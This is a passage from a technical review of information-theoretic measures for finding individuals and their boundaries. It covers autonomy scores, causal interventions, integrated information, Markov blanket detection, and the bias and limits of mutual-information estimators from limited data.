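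- **Inward**: how often a flip just outside the boundary changes system cells that it could have reached.
- **Retained**: how often a flip inside the system still makes a difference there in the second half of the observation period, while the experimenter holds every environment cell at the value it would have had without the flip.

"Coupling" is the retained score multiplied by the sum of the other two, so it ranges from 0 to 2. The scores are densities rather than totals because many changed cells can carry the same bit.

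LuValle and colleagues ran the test on a ring of 10 system cells and 200 environment cells, with one rule for each region. They sampled 2,000 pairs of rules and used 16 random starting states for each pair. They made the flips after 64 updates and followed their effects for another 32. Coupling was positive in 1,625 pairs and zero in 375. Inward influence was stronger in 900 of the positive pairs and outward influence in 725. Average coupling was only 0.023.

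They also ran a few pairs from 128 starting states each:

| System rule and environment rule | Outward | Inward | Retained | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 in 18 | 0.260 | 0.362 | 0.416 | 0.259 |
| 30 in 2 | 0.134 | 0.101 | 0.299 | 0.070 |
| 110 in 60 | 0.026 | 0.148 | 0.326 | 0.057 |
| 250 in 30 | 0.059 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last pair, all the influence across the boundary goes outward, but the system keeps no trace of the flip. Strong influence on the surroundings is therefore no evidence that something persists inside. Holding the environment fixed lowers the retained score from 0.444 to 0.388 for rule 30 in rule 45, but raises it from 0.172 to 0.272 for rule 45 in rule 2, so feedback through the environment can either preserve a disturbance or suppress it.

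A separate experiment tested whether causal information is enough for useful behaviour. A controller had to match an unpredictable bit using a sensor, an internal channel and an actuator, with error rates of 10%, 5% and 10% respectively. One version acted on what it sensed, and the other did the opposite. The three stages carried 0.531, 0.714 and 0.531 bits in both versions, but the first succeeded in 78.8% of its 100,000 trials and the second in 21.2% of its 100,000.

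LuValle and colleagues also prove that if the error rate ε on this task is below one half, each stage must carry at least 1 − H(ε) bits of information, where H(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. A success rate of 78.8% therefore requires at least 0.25 bits at every stage. The proof assumes that the controller cannot predict the challenge and that no other route leads from the challenge to the response. It applies to this kind of task, not to the cellular-automaton scores.

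LuValle and colleagues point out that the retained score does not measure self-maintenance, because a system that repairs damage may quickly erase a flipped bit. This is also a serious problem for Â. If a body returns to 37 °C by the next reading whatever temperature an experimenter sets, the set temperature does not predict that reading, and its Â is zero. The body's regulation is a large part of what makes it an individual, but it produces the same Â as an absence of influence. An analyst should therefore also set variables that the system does not correct, such as the thermostat's target temperature, and test separately whether the system survives the disturbance.

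### When nobody can intervene

A simulation allows exact interventions. Bourrat considers a randomized trial the closest approximation outside a simulation, but an analyst cannot run a trial on a fossil colony or a company's past.

An analyst who knows the causal structure can sometimes calculate Â from observations alone. The analyst identifies the variables that influence both the system's present and next states, then averages the next-state probabilities over them, as in the formula for set states. The average should leave out variables through which the system acts on its own future, such as the notebook. This works for the persistent driver because the system and environment differ 13.3% of the time, often enough to show that only the environment affects the system's next state.

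The method fails if some combinations of system and environment states never occur. As Janzing and colleagues note, observation cannot show how a mechanism would respond to such combinations, even when we know the causal diagram. In the example of the permanent bit and its perfect copy, the system might hold the bit while the environment copies it, or the reverse. Â is 1 bit in the first case and zero in the second, and the analyst should report both possibilities.

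The colonial score, A, is of more limited use here. Janzing and colleagues prove that conditional mutual information is never larger than the strength of the causal link, measured by cutting it, and that the two are equal if the causes are independent. So if there are no hidden common causes, a positive A means that the system's present state directly affects its next one. A score of zero is inconclusive, because the persistent driver and the permanent bit with a perfect copy both score zero.

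Time-series methods have similar limits. *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect* (2008) compares transfer entropy with information flow in cellular automata, treating the first as a measure of prediction and the second as a measure of the effect of setting a variable. According to *A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation* (2022), a version of transfer entropy that also conditions on other possible sources can approximate information flow if the analyst selects the right sources. Selecting them requires some of the causal knowledge that the analyst hoped to get from the data. *How else can we define Information Flow* proves more generally that no definition based only on observation can both guarantee an unbroken path for the information and match a counterfactual definition in every case.

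Accidents can sometimes replace experiments. If a power cut resets some machines in a factory regardless of what they were doing, an analyst can compare their later states with those of the other machines to see how much a machine's present state affects its future. The analyst has to check that the power cut did not also change the machines' surroundings. Otherwise, the comparison would mix the effect of the reset with the effect of the changed surroundings.

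## Searching for the boundary

All the calculations so far began with a system already separated from its environment. To find an individual in unlabelled measurements, an analyst has to score many possible systems and choose among them. With n variables there are 2ⁿ − 2 candidates, because each variable can be inside or outside the system, and neither the system nor the environment can be empty. Ten variables give 1,022 candidates, and fifty give about 10¹⁵. A computer scoring a million candidates per second would need 36 years to score all the candidates for fifty variables, and the analyst would have to estimate every score from the same limited data.

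A faster computer would not solve the main problem, which is that no candidate can score higher than a larger system that contains it.

### Why a larger system never scores lower

Krakauer and colleagues consider a system S that takes in some extra variables, ΔS, and leaves a smaller environment, E′. The chain rule splits the enlarged system's organismal score into the old score and two additions:

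A*′ = A* + I(S_n+1, ΔS_n+1; ΔS_n | S_n) + I(ΔS_n+1; S_n | S_n+1)

The first addition is what the newcomers' present states contribute to predicting the enlarged system. The second is what the old system's present state reveals about the newcomers' next states, beyond what its own next state reveals. Conditional mutual information is never negative, so A* can only rise or stay the same. The colonial score behaves in the same way:

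A′ = A + I(S_n+1; ΔS_n | E′_n) + I(ΔS_n+1; S_n, ΔS_n | E′_n, S_n+1)

Environmental determination has a term with a minus sign:

nC′ = nC − I(S_n+1; ΔS_n | S_n) + I(ΔS_n+1; E′_n | S_n, ΔS_n, S_n+1)

The subtracted term is influence that used to cross the boundary and is now internal. The added term is the remaining environment's influence on the newly included parts. Either can be larger, so nC can rise or fall. Once the system includes everything in the model, no environment remains and nC is zero.

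For example, the own-memory bit y could share a world with a coin and a follower. The coin is flipped again at every step, and the follower takes on the coin's current value with probability 0.881. Neither is connected to y.

| System | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0.473 | 0.473 | 0 |
| y and the follower | 0.473 | 0.473 | 0.473 |
| y, the follower and the coin | 0.946 | 0.946 | 0 |

An analyst who maximized A* or A would conclude that all three variables form one individual. Maximizing would also group two unrelated bits like y, since each scores 0.473 bits alone and the pair scores 0.946. Minimizing nC would not help, because y alone and the whole world tie at zero.

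This result means that the procedure in the 2014 preprint fails, because it relies on self-prediction to stop improving at the boundary. Adding the limbs of a second animal raises the score, since the enlarged system's future includes those limbs and their present position helps to predict their next one. Krakauer and colleagues expected that adding them would be unlikely to improve the prediction. The procedure excludes only variables that add no new predictive information, such as fresh coin tosses and exact duplicates.

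The intuition behind the procedure is sound if the target stays fixed, because a second animal's limbs do not help to predict the first animal. But the analyst must then choose the target in advance, and the system will include any outside influence that cannot be predicted from the target, such as the weather.

### Comparing the stopping rules

Krakauer and colleagues conclude that precise boundaries would require a cost on system size, but they do not propose a formula. Four small worlds, each with two units, show how this and other rules behave:

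- **Unrelated**: each unit keeps its own value with probability 0.881.
- **Matching**: both units hold the same value permanently, which is +1 in half the runs and −1 in the other half.
- **Exchanging**: the units start with independent random values and swap them at every step.
- **Driver and follower**: one unit changes slowly and the other tends to copy it, as in the persistent-driver setting.

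| World | A* of each unit | A* of the pair | Pair, divided by size | Pair, divided by entropy | nC of each unit | Whole minus sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.473, 0.473 | 0.946 | 0.473 | 0.473 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Matching | 1, 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0, 0 | −1 |
| Exchanging | 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Driver and follower | 0.870, 0.239 | 0.908 | 0.454 | 0.580 | 0, 0.234 | −0.201 |

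Each unit has an entropy of 1 bit, so dividing its score by size or entropy changes nothing. A reasonable rule should treat the exchanging pair as one individual and the unrelated pair as two. It should also treat the driver and follower as two, since the follower responds to the driver as a thermometer responds to the weather.

The simplest penalty on size subtracts a fixed number of bits per variable. In the unrelated world, a penalty below 0.473 bits makes the pair the best system, and a higher one excludes both units, so no fixed penalty makes a single unit the best system. A penalty that grows faster than size can. For example, if the penalty for k variables is 0.2k² bits, one unit scores 0.273 bits after the penalty and the pair only 0.146.

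The same penalty would break up a larger individual. Suppose that ten units form a ring, and each copies its neighbour at every step. With independent random starting values, the ring scores 10 bits but incurs a penalty of 20. A stretch of two or three units scores 0.2 bits after the penalty, the most of any stretch. The analyst's choice of penalty therefore largely determines how big an individual can be.

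Dividing the score by size produces a tie in the unrelated world and correctly joins the exchanging pair. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies a size-normalized score to simulated ecosystems. But such a score falls whenever an added part contributes less than the current average, so if an animal had one very predictable organ, the measure would select that organ as the individual instead of the whole animal.

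Dividing by entropy, as Bourrat does with the causal score Â, removes the advantage of having more possible states. But the resulting score gives ties in both the unrelated and the matching worlds, so it needs another rule to break them.

Bourrat points out that even the causal score cannot distinguish an individual from part of one, such as a tissue or half an organism. Suppose the matching units are two halves of a body, and each maintains its own copy of the same bit, much as cells maintain copies of a genome. Setting one half's state gives an Â of 1 bit, and so does setting both halves at the frequencies with which their joint states occur.

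As a possible repair, Bourrat suggests that, for a given timescale, individuals exist only at the coarsest description for which Â is maximal. This condition selects the whole body over either half, but it also merges the two unrelated units, because the pair has the higher Â. Dividing Â by entropy produces a tie, and the condition still selects the pair because it is the coarser description. Bourrat leaves a more precise condition to future work.

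In *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, Fagan (2026) instead proposes looking for the smallest boundary that maximizes physical efficiency, meaning the goal-directed work a system does for each unit of information it irreversibly processes or preserves. Choosing the smallest system when scores tie in the two-unit worlds would keep the unrelated units apart, but it would also cut the body in half. Fagan's measure also requires someone to specify the goal.

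Another approach uses nC. The 2014 preprint interprets a high nC as a sign that the analyst has chosen the wrong unit. Both versions of the theory suggest looking for expansions that raise the individuality score and lower nC. This criterion joins the exchanging pair, where A* rises from 0 to 2 bits and nC falls from 1 to 0, and keeps the unrelated units apart, because their nC is already 0 and cannot fall.

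For the driver and follower, the result depends on where the search starts. If it starts from the follower, adding the driver raises A* and reduces nC to zero, so the thermometer's boundary expands to include the weather. If it starts from the driver, nC is already zero and the search stops.

Whole-minus-sum integration compares a system with its own parts. For two units, X and Y, it is

I(X_n+1, Y_n+1; X_n, Y_n) − I(X_n+1; X_n) − I(Y_n+1; Y_n)

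It gives zero for the unrelated units and 2 bits for the exchanging pair, as it should. For the matching pair it gives −1 bit, because it subtracts the same bit twice. *Measuring Integrated Information* (2018) concludes that a positive value shows that the whole predicts the future better than its parts do, but that a zero or negative value does not show the opposite.

*Beyond integrated information* (2019) traces the negative values to redundancy, the information present in both parts before and after the step, and adds this amount back. The corrected value for the matching pair is zero, the same as for two unrelated parts.

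No rule that uses only the observed states can reliably classify the matching pair. As with the earlier pair that always held opposite values, only an intervention can show whether each half keeps its own value or copies the other.

### Integrated information as a border

Integrated information theory calculates its measure, Φ, from the mechanism instead of the observed record. Φ is roughly the amount of mutual constraint that the least damaging cut of a set destroys. If some cut destroys none, Φ is zero.

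Many sets within one network can have a positive Φ. Under the theory, the border therefore goes around a set whose Φ is higher than that of any larger or smaller set that overlaps it. Unlike A*, Φ can fall when a set grows, because a loosely connected added element is easy to cut off from the rest.

This rule handles the two-unit worlds well. The unrelated pair has a Φ of zero, and so do the driver and follower, because no information flows back to the driver. The exchanging pair forms a whole. The matching pair does too if each unit copies the other, but not if each keeps its own value.

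Larissa Albantakis and colleagues have used the rule to find the borders of simulated agents. *A macro agent and its actions* (2020) analyses an agent whose sensors and motors surround a core of three units, A, B and C. The core's 43 smaller elements alone have about 9 trillion subsets, so checking every possible set would have been impractical. The researchers instead used the fact that Φ can be positive only if every element of a set can influence every other, directly or through intermediate elements. This was enough to show that adding or removing any element would lower the core's Φ, so the border runs around the core and leaves the sensors and motors outside.

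*A Tale of Two Animats* (2017) reports a similar result. The agent's whole control network is not integrated, but a smaller set with internal feedback is, and the paper calls this set a "brain" within the larger one. *How causal analysis can reveal autonomy in models of biological systems* (2017) applies the method to a network of on-off units that models how fission yeast controls cell division, and finds causal borders that earlier analyses of the model had missed.

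The rule gives a definite boundary, but it can differ from the one a biologist would draw. It places an agent's sensors and motors in the environment, even though an animal's eyes and muscles are part of the animal. Some of Albantakis's maze-solving agents had no loops between units, and the rule identifies no multi-unit individual in them. The boundary is also specific to the network's current state and could move when that state changes.

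Keeping only the maximal set also conflicts with Krakauer and colleagues' view that individuals can be nested. A cell overlaps the body that contains it, so at most one of them, the one with the higher Φ, can be kept.

Φ also has more than one possible definition. Tegmark (2016), in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information*, classifies the possible measures by how they split the system, which probability distributions they compare and how they compare them. Of the 420 resulting combinations, only a handful meet a minimum set of desirable properties, and some of those are identical.

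Brain researchers use a simpler method related to the rule that allows nesting. *Exploring complex and integrated information during sleep* describes this method, which starts with a network of directed connections. For each way to cut a set in two, the analyst adds up the connection strengths in each direction and keeps the smaller sum. The set's score is the lowest of these sums over all possible cuts. A "main complex" is a set that scores higher than the sets it contains and the sets that contain it.

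For example, suppose A and B are connected with strength 3 in each direction, and B and C with strength 1. The set AB scores 3, but the set ABC scores only 1 because separating C from the others cuts only connections of strength 1. AB is the main complex, and ABC is a weaker complex that contains it. *Association of Bidirectional Network Cores in the Brain with Perceptual Awareness* uses the same method to divide brain networks into nested cores. The method would give zero for the driver and follower, as Φ does, but its results depend on how well the connection strengths represent real influence.

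### Searching without trying every set

Even with a good stopping rule, an analyst with fifty variables needs a way to skip most of the candidate sets. Greedy growth starts with one variable, repeatedly adds the one that improves the score most, and stops when no addition improves it. With fifty variables, this takes at most about 1,200 comparisons from each starting point.

Greedy growth can miss synergistic information. If a unit's next value indicates whether two independent fair bits differ, adding either bit alone does not improve the prediction, so the search stops even though adding both would make the prediction perfect.

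*High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) addresses this problem in a related search. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. The algorithm looks for the blanket of one chosen variable. It first grows the blanket by testing each candidate together with up to k others, then removes candidates that turn out to be unnecessary. If the tests are accurate and k is large enough for the dependencies involved, the first phase finds every member of the blanket. Testing candidates jointly requires more tests, since 49 candidates form 1,176 pairs and 18,424 triples.

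*Neural Autoregressive Flows for Markov Boundary Learning* (2026) scores candidate sets by how much uncertainty they leave about the target. Both methods find what surrounds a target that someone has already chosen, but they don't determine which targets belong together as one individual.

Clustering needs no initial target. It starts with every element separate and repeatedly joins the two most closely related groups, so fifty elements need only 49 mergers. *Defining and finding lifelike entities with a lazy filter* (2025) describes an algorithm of this kind for simulated particles. It builds a tree of nested clusters, mostly from the bottom up, and treats each cluster as a possible entity whose "lifeness" one can measure. Such a tree suits nested individuals, but ordinary clustering can't undo an early wrong merger or produce clusters that partly overlap.

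Searching for Φ is harder because the analyst must find the weakest cut within every candidate set. With ten variables, there are already 28,501 ways to choose a set and divide it in two. *Fast and exact search for the partition with minimal information loss* (2017) shows that one measure, the mutual information between the two sides of a cut, has a diminishing-returns property. This allows an existing method, Queyranne's algorithm, to find the weakest cut exactly without trying every cut.

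*Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* (2017) tested the algorithm on two measures that lack this property. The algorithm still estimated the weakest cut effectively, though it wasn't guaranteed to find it. Doubling the number of variables multiplied the running time by about 8 for one measure and 27 for the other. By comparison, trying every cut takes about 33 million times longer with 50 variables than with 25. These methods speed up the search for a cut, but the analyst still has to decide which sets of variables to examine.

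### Dynamic Markov blanket detection

A third strategy, relaxation, replaces the choice between inside and outside with probabilities that an algorithm can adjust gradually. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) uses relaxation to search for objects whose boundaries can move.

Beck and Ramstead start from the problem that every microscopic element has a Markov blanket at every moment, so having one is not enough to make something an object. They therefore also look for the labels that give the simplest good description of the whole system.

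For a single object, the model has three small groups of summary variables: s for the environment, b for the boundary and z for the interior. At each step, s depends on s and b, z depends on z and b, and b depends on all three. The environment and interior can therefore affect each other only through the boundary. Each measured element has a label that links it to one of the three groups. Labels can change over time, but an element cannot move from the interior to the environment without passing through the boundary.

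The algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and estimating the summary variables, and then updates the rules that connect them. Because a run can end in a poor solution, Beck and Ramstead ran the algorithm at least ten times on each data set. They kept the run with the highest lower bound on the probability of the data, a criterion that also penalizes unnecessary complexity.

In a simulated Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that pass on momentum when they collide, an older method with fixed boundaries always picked out the middle ball. The new algorithm usually labelled the moving balls as the object and the stationary ones as the environment, with a boundary that appeared briefly during collisions. Its second most common solution made the stationary balls the boundary between an object on one side and an environment on the other. People also see the cradle in both ways,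 so the result is reasonable, but it means the data did not determine a single boundary.

On a burning fuse, the best solutions labelled the flame as the object, with a boundary at its front and back. Some runs labelled the burnt section as the object instead, but these had lower bounds. Since the algorithm counts a flame as an object, it is open to Ramstead's own objection about hurricanes.

Two other tests raise doubts about what the labels represent. In the Lorenz system, a single point moves chaotically between two regions. The algorithm labelled the point "object" in one region and "environment" in the other, so the label marked a phase of the point's behaviour rather than a separate thing. In a simulation where particles organize themselves into a cell-like form, the algorithm could use up to 11 objects and found five: a disordered state, two stages of the membrane and two stages of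 the nucleus. It did not label the whole cell as one individual.

Beck and Ramstead claim only that good labels help with prediction and compression, not that their objects have special metaphysical status. They acknowledge that this version is unreliable for forecasting, partly because it treats nonlinear behaviour as noise.

Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, extends the algorithm for product designers by penalizing boundaries that fail to meet stated requirements. When the data fit several boundaries, the requirements determine which one is chosen, and when the data contain no information, the requirements alone determine the answer. This is useful for designing a cup, but someone trying to discover an individual would need to show that the same boundary appears without the requirements.

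An analyst can test any of these searches by adding a variable from an unrelated recording. If the search includes that variable in the individual, the stopping rule is probably rewarding size. The test works best with a variable whose past predicts its future well, because adding random noise doesn't raise even the plain organismal score.

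## Estimating the scores from limited data

Every score so far was calculated from probabilities that a stated rule fixed exactly. With real measurements, an analyst has to estimate the probabilities from a limited number of readings. The resulting errors don't average out, and the most common estimation method favours large systems, as the scores already do.

### Counting and its upward bias

The simplest method, the plug-in estimator, counts how often each combination of states occurs and treats the frequencies as probabilities. In a short record of fair coin tosses, heads will follow heads slightly more or less than half the time by chance, and either deviation looks like information about the next toss. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* explains that because mutual information cannot be negative, this noise produces a positive result even when the true value is zero.

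Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the size of the error for independent samples. With r possible states and N samples, the plug-in entropy is too low by about (r − 1)/2N nats on average (a nat is 1.44 bits). Mutual information equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y). The joint entropy has the most states, so it is the most underestimated, and subtracting it leaves an excess of about

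(|X| − 1)(|Y| − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits

where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of states. For the organismal score of K binary variables, both numbers are 2ᴷ, so each added variable roughly quadruples the excess. The table shows what happens with 10,000 samples if the system is a set of fair coins that someone tosses afresh at every step. The true score is zero in every row.

| Coins in the system | Possible pairs of present and next states | Excess from the formula | A* from counting | A* per coin |
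|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 65,536 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 75 | 6.6 | 0.66 |

The formula assumes that most pairs of present and next states occur several times. It no longer applies with ten coins, where it gives 75 bits even though ten binary variables can carry at most 10 bits. Counting the pairs gives 6.6 bits because almost every pair occurs only once, which makes each present state appear to predict the next one well.

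An analyst who compared groups of different sizes would conclude that the largest group of coins was the strongest individual. Dividing by size doesn't solve the problem, because the ten coins still score 0.66 bits each, more than the 0.473 bits of the own-memory unit, which, unlike the coins, does carry information forward.

The colonial score A and environmental determination nC have a larger upward bias than A* because they require a separate table for each state of the known variable, which multiplies the bias by the number of those states. With 10,000 samples of three coins in an environment of four coins, the bias is 0.004 bits for A*, 0.057 for A and 0.061 for nC. Here A exceeds A* only because the data are limited, although such a difference would normally indicate synergy.

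In *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) found the same imbalance in simulated and real brain recordings. If the target has S states and each source has R, the bias of synergistic information grows as SR²/N, while the bias of shared information grows no faster than SR/N. Without a correction, a system whose information is mostly shared can appear to be mostly synergistic.

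### Correcting the bias

The obvious correction, subtracting the value the formula gives, requires the true number of possible states. *Information-theoretic analyses of neural data to minimize the effect of researchers' assumptions* (2022) points out that this number is usually unknown in experiments. The number of states observed is only a lower limit on it.

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) shows how corrections for limited data fail when data are sparse. It estimates the mutual information between an input's class and the region of a neural network's input space that contains it. With fewer than 5 occupied regions per 100 samples, the correction lowered the estimate by 0.11 bits on average, less than the variation between training runs. With more than 30, the average corrected estimate was −1.15 bits, which is impossible because mutual information cannot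 be negative.

Three other corrections failed less visibly. Above 90 regions per 100 samples, they gave averages within 0.07 bits of the maximum, which the uncorrected estimate approaches regardless of what the network has learned. The uncorrected estimates also varied less between runs with sparse data (0.025 bits) than with plentiful data (0.148 bits), so getting the same score from repeated runs is no evidence that it is accurate.

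Lorenz and colleagues tested two corrections that don't require knowing the number of states. One recalculates the score on half and a quarter of the data, then extrapolates to an unlimited sample. The other shuffles the data to destroy the relationship between sources and target, recalculates the score, and subtracts the result from the original. With enough data, the first usually slightly overestimated synergy and the second slightly underestimated it, so together they give a plausible range. A weighted combination of the two worked best.

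Both corrections were reliable when N exceeded 4SR². If the system and environment each have K binary variables, the threshold is 4 × 8ᴷ samples, which is 2,048 for three variables, 16,384 for four and about a million for six. By this rule, 10,000 samples are enough to decompose the information of a three-variable system but not a four-variable one.

### Estimators that assume more

An analyst who cannot collect more data can make assumptions about how the variables are related. If the present and next values are jointly normal and have a correlation of ρ, their mutual information is

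−½ log₂(1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.8 gives 0.74 bits. For groups, a similar formula uses all the correlations between variables. When K variables have little relation to their past, its excess is about K²/(2N ln 2) bits, or 0.007 bits for ten variables and 10,000 samples, compared with 6.6 bits from counting. (Dividing by group size, as *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* does with its Gaussian estimates, removes only part of this excess.)

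However, the formula, like G-autonomy, detects only linear relationships, so it gives a score of zero to a quantity that keeps its size but changes sign at random. In two of the three sets of nerve-cell recordings that Lorenz and colleagues analysed, the Gaussian method found extremely little information. It suits smooth aggregate signals better than counts or on-off states.

Nearest-neighbour estimators do not require a particular shape of distribution. To estimate nC, the analyst treats each time step as a point whose coordinates are the system's next state S′, its present state S and the environment's present state E. The analyst finds the distance to the k-th nearest point, then counts how many points lie within that distance when some of the coordinates are ignored. In the version that *The Network Adaptive Market Hypothesis* (2026) uses, with k = 4, the estimate in nats is

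ψ(k) − ⟨ψ(n_S′S + 1) + ψ(n_ES + 1) − ψ(n_S + 1)⟩

Each n is a count that uses only the coordinates in its subscript. The digamma function, ψ, is close to a logarithm for large counts, and the angle brackets denote an average over all points.

The nearest-neighbour estimate works if the probability density is nearly constant within each neighbourhood. In many dimensions, even the nearest points are far apart, so this assumption fails. Identical readings cause a different problem. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* found that between 23% and 78% of the points were exact duplicates in five of its networks. The nearest-neighbour estimate was negative for four of them, and as low as −3.07 bits, while counting regions gave 0.4 to 0.9 bits. A sensor that records zero for everything below its detection limit could cause the same problem.

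Neural estimators train a network, called a critic, to tell real pairs of present and next states from mismatched ones. If T is the critic's output, then

I(S_n+1; S_n) ≥ average of T over real pairs − ln(average of eᵀ over mismatched pairs)

in nats. A better critic gives a higher lower bound. In a popular variant called InfoNCE, the critic picks the true next state from a batch of candidates, so the estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size. For a batch of 128, this is 7 bits.

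The ceiling is a serious problem for A, which an analyst would calculate as the difference between two estimates. Suppose the system and environment together give 12 bits about the system's next state, and the environment alone gives 9. The true A is 3 bits, but if both estimates stop at 7, the calculated A is zero. *TENDE* (2025), which introduces a neural estimator for the kind of information flow that nC measures, warns more generally that errors can propagate through such differences. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) presents a modified InfoNCE whose estimates stayed close to the true values from 2 to 10 bits with batches of only 64.

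### What recent benchmarks found

Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared nearest-neighbour estimators, critics and generative models, which learn to reproduce the data, on problems with known answers. No type was best on every problem. Nearest-neighbour estimators were better than critics in low dimensions and needed less computation. Critics worked with as few as 500 samples when mutual information was low, but could not measure high values. Generative models performed best with high dimensions and high mutual information, but they needed the most data and tended to overestimate when they had too little.

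Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, found that the accuracy of an estimate depends less on the number of measurements than on the number of hidden variables that connect them. They generated two sets of 500 measurements that shared 4 bits of information. When ten hidden variables carried the 4 bits, 256 samples were enough for a nearly perfect estimate. When the same 4 bits were spread over 500 hidden variables, the estimate was far too low even with about 100,000 samples.

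A neural estimator could score a colony coordinated by a few variables higher than one in which thousands of weak interactions carry just as much information. Counting tends to do the opposite, because it gives candidates higher scores for having many states. If the two methods rank candidate boundaries differently, the difference may come from the estimators rather than the colony.

### The formal limit on lower bounds

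McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that applies to every estimator. Suppose that a procedure takes N independent samples and produces a lower bound on mutual information. Suppose also that the bound is correct with a probability of at least 99% whatever distribution the samples come from. Then for any distribution and at least 50 samples, there is a 96% or greater chance that the bound is no higher than

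2 ln N + 5 nats

This is about 34 bits for 10,000 samples and 47 bits for a million.

The proof relies on how rarely samples repeat when there are many possible states. Suppose that 10,000 readings are all different. If the system had 10 billion equally likely states, only about one record of this length in 200 would contain a repeat. The readings therefore cannot show whether there are 10 billion states or vastly more. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, and the entropy of 10 billion equally likely states is about 33 bits, so a guaranteed minimum that holds in both cases can't be much higher than 33 bits.

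The theorem limits the lower bound that samples can guarantee, not the true score. This limit is irrelevant to small systems. Ten binary variables, for example, have an organismal score of at most 10 bits, well below the limit for 10,000 samples. For large systems, the limit matters. Guaranteeing without assumptions that a brain region carries at least 200 bits into its next state would take more than 10²⁹ samples. Guaranteed bounds also cannot rank two large candidates whose true scores are both above the limit.

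An analyst can still get a higher guaranteed bound by assuming, for example, that the distribution is normal, but the guarantee then depends on that assumption. McAllester and Stratos instead give up the guarantee. They suggest training one model to predict a variable on its own and another to predict it from the other variable, then subtracting the second model's average prediction error from the first's. The result can be too high or too low, but in their experiments it tracked large values better than the lower bounds did. *ATEMPO* (2026) includes a time-series version among its comparison methods, with neural classifiers as the two models.

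### Drift, hidden variables and noise

More data reduces sampling error, but it doesn't help if the data fail to match the model.

Most estimators assume that the probabilities stay the same throughout the record. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time in the first half of a long record and 10% in the second, and no toss affects the next. The score within each half is zero, but over the whole record successive tosses match 82% of the time, and the score is 0.32 bits.

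With many runs of the same process, an analyst can estimate the probabilities across runs at each time step. Someone with a single run has to divide it into shorter windows, which increases the upward bias. For three binary variables, this bias rises from 0.004 bits with 10,000 samples to 0.07 bits in a window of 500, and averaging the windows does not remove it.

A hidden variable can change how a score is divided even with unlimited data. Suppose that the persistent driver has two followers instead of one, and neither affects the other. One unit is the system, and the environment consists of whatever else the analyst recorded:

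| Recorded environment | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver and the other unit | 0.239 | 0 | 0.234 |
| The other unit only | 0.239 | 0.077 | 0.077 |

If the record includes the driver, neither the system nor the other unit adds anything to the prediction of the system's future. If the driver is missing, each unit is an imperfect measurement of it, and the two together give a better estimate than either alone. The system then appears to have some autonomy, and the other unit appears to influence it. These dependences are real, so a significance test will confirm them if there are enough data, but neither unit causes them.

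In the model of system and environment, earlier readings cannot improve the prediction once the present readings of both units are known. If they improve it in practice, this suggests that a variable is missing or that the time step is wrong, but it does not show which variable is missing.

Measurement noise can raise or lower the scores. If a sensor misreads the own-memory unit 10% of the time, A* falls from 0.473 to 0.179 bits. But if the sensor instead misreads the environment in the persistent-driver setting, the system's A rises from zero to 0.062 bits, because the system's state helps correct the faulty reading of the driver. A sensor whose calibration drifts slowly can also raise A*, since its errors are predictable.

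For continuous quantities, measurement precision can determine the score almost entirely. If a temperature stays constant within each run but varies between runs, the two readings from a run differ only because of sensor noise. Once that noise is small, each further tenfold reduction adds about 3.3 bits to A*. Scores are therefore comparable only between candidates measured at the same precision.

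### Checking an estimate

The best first test is a simulation whose true scores are known, with the same number of samples, variables and states as the real data. Fresh coins show how large a score the estimator produces when the true score is zero, and the own-memory unit shows whether it detects real persistence. Foresti and colleagues distort each variable with a reversible function, which leaves the true mutual information unchanged. In their tests, this made every type of estimator much less accurate, so an analyst should try it before trusting a method that works on normally distributed data.

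For the real data, the usual test compares the score with those of surrogates, which are altered copies of the record without the relationship in question. The alteration has to suit the score:

- For A*, the analyst shuffles the next states among the present ones.
- For A, the analyst shuffles the system's present states only among time steps with the same environmental state, which preserves both states' relationships with the environment.
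- For nC, the analyst replaces the environment's record with an artificial series that has the same values and rhythm. Ordinary shuffling would destroy the rhythm, which can make a coincidence between two slowly changing series look significant.

Surrogates that preserve rhythm are unsuitable for A*, because that rhythm is a large part of what A* measures.

*The Network Adaptive Market Hypothesis* subtracts the average surrogate score from the estimate to reduce bias. With B surrogates, it also calculates the p-value

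p = (1 + number of surrogates scoring at least as high) / (B + 1)

A low p-value shows that the dependence is unlikely to be zero, but showing that one boundary is better than another requires a confidence interval for the difference between their scores.

Unique, shared and synergistic information have to be compared differently, because their proportions depend on the total. In *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024) give an example in which the target is the average of two correlated sources plus noise. With little noise, the sources provide 1.12 bits of synergistic information and 0.88 bits of shared information about the target. When the noise variance is 100 times greater, they provide 0.03 bits of synergistic information and 0.07 bits of shared information. Shared information is now the larger part, even though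 the sources have the same relationship to the target. Dividing both amounts by the total does not change which is larger.

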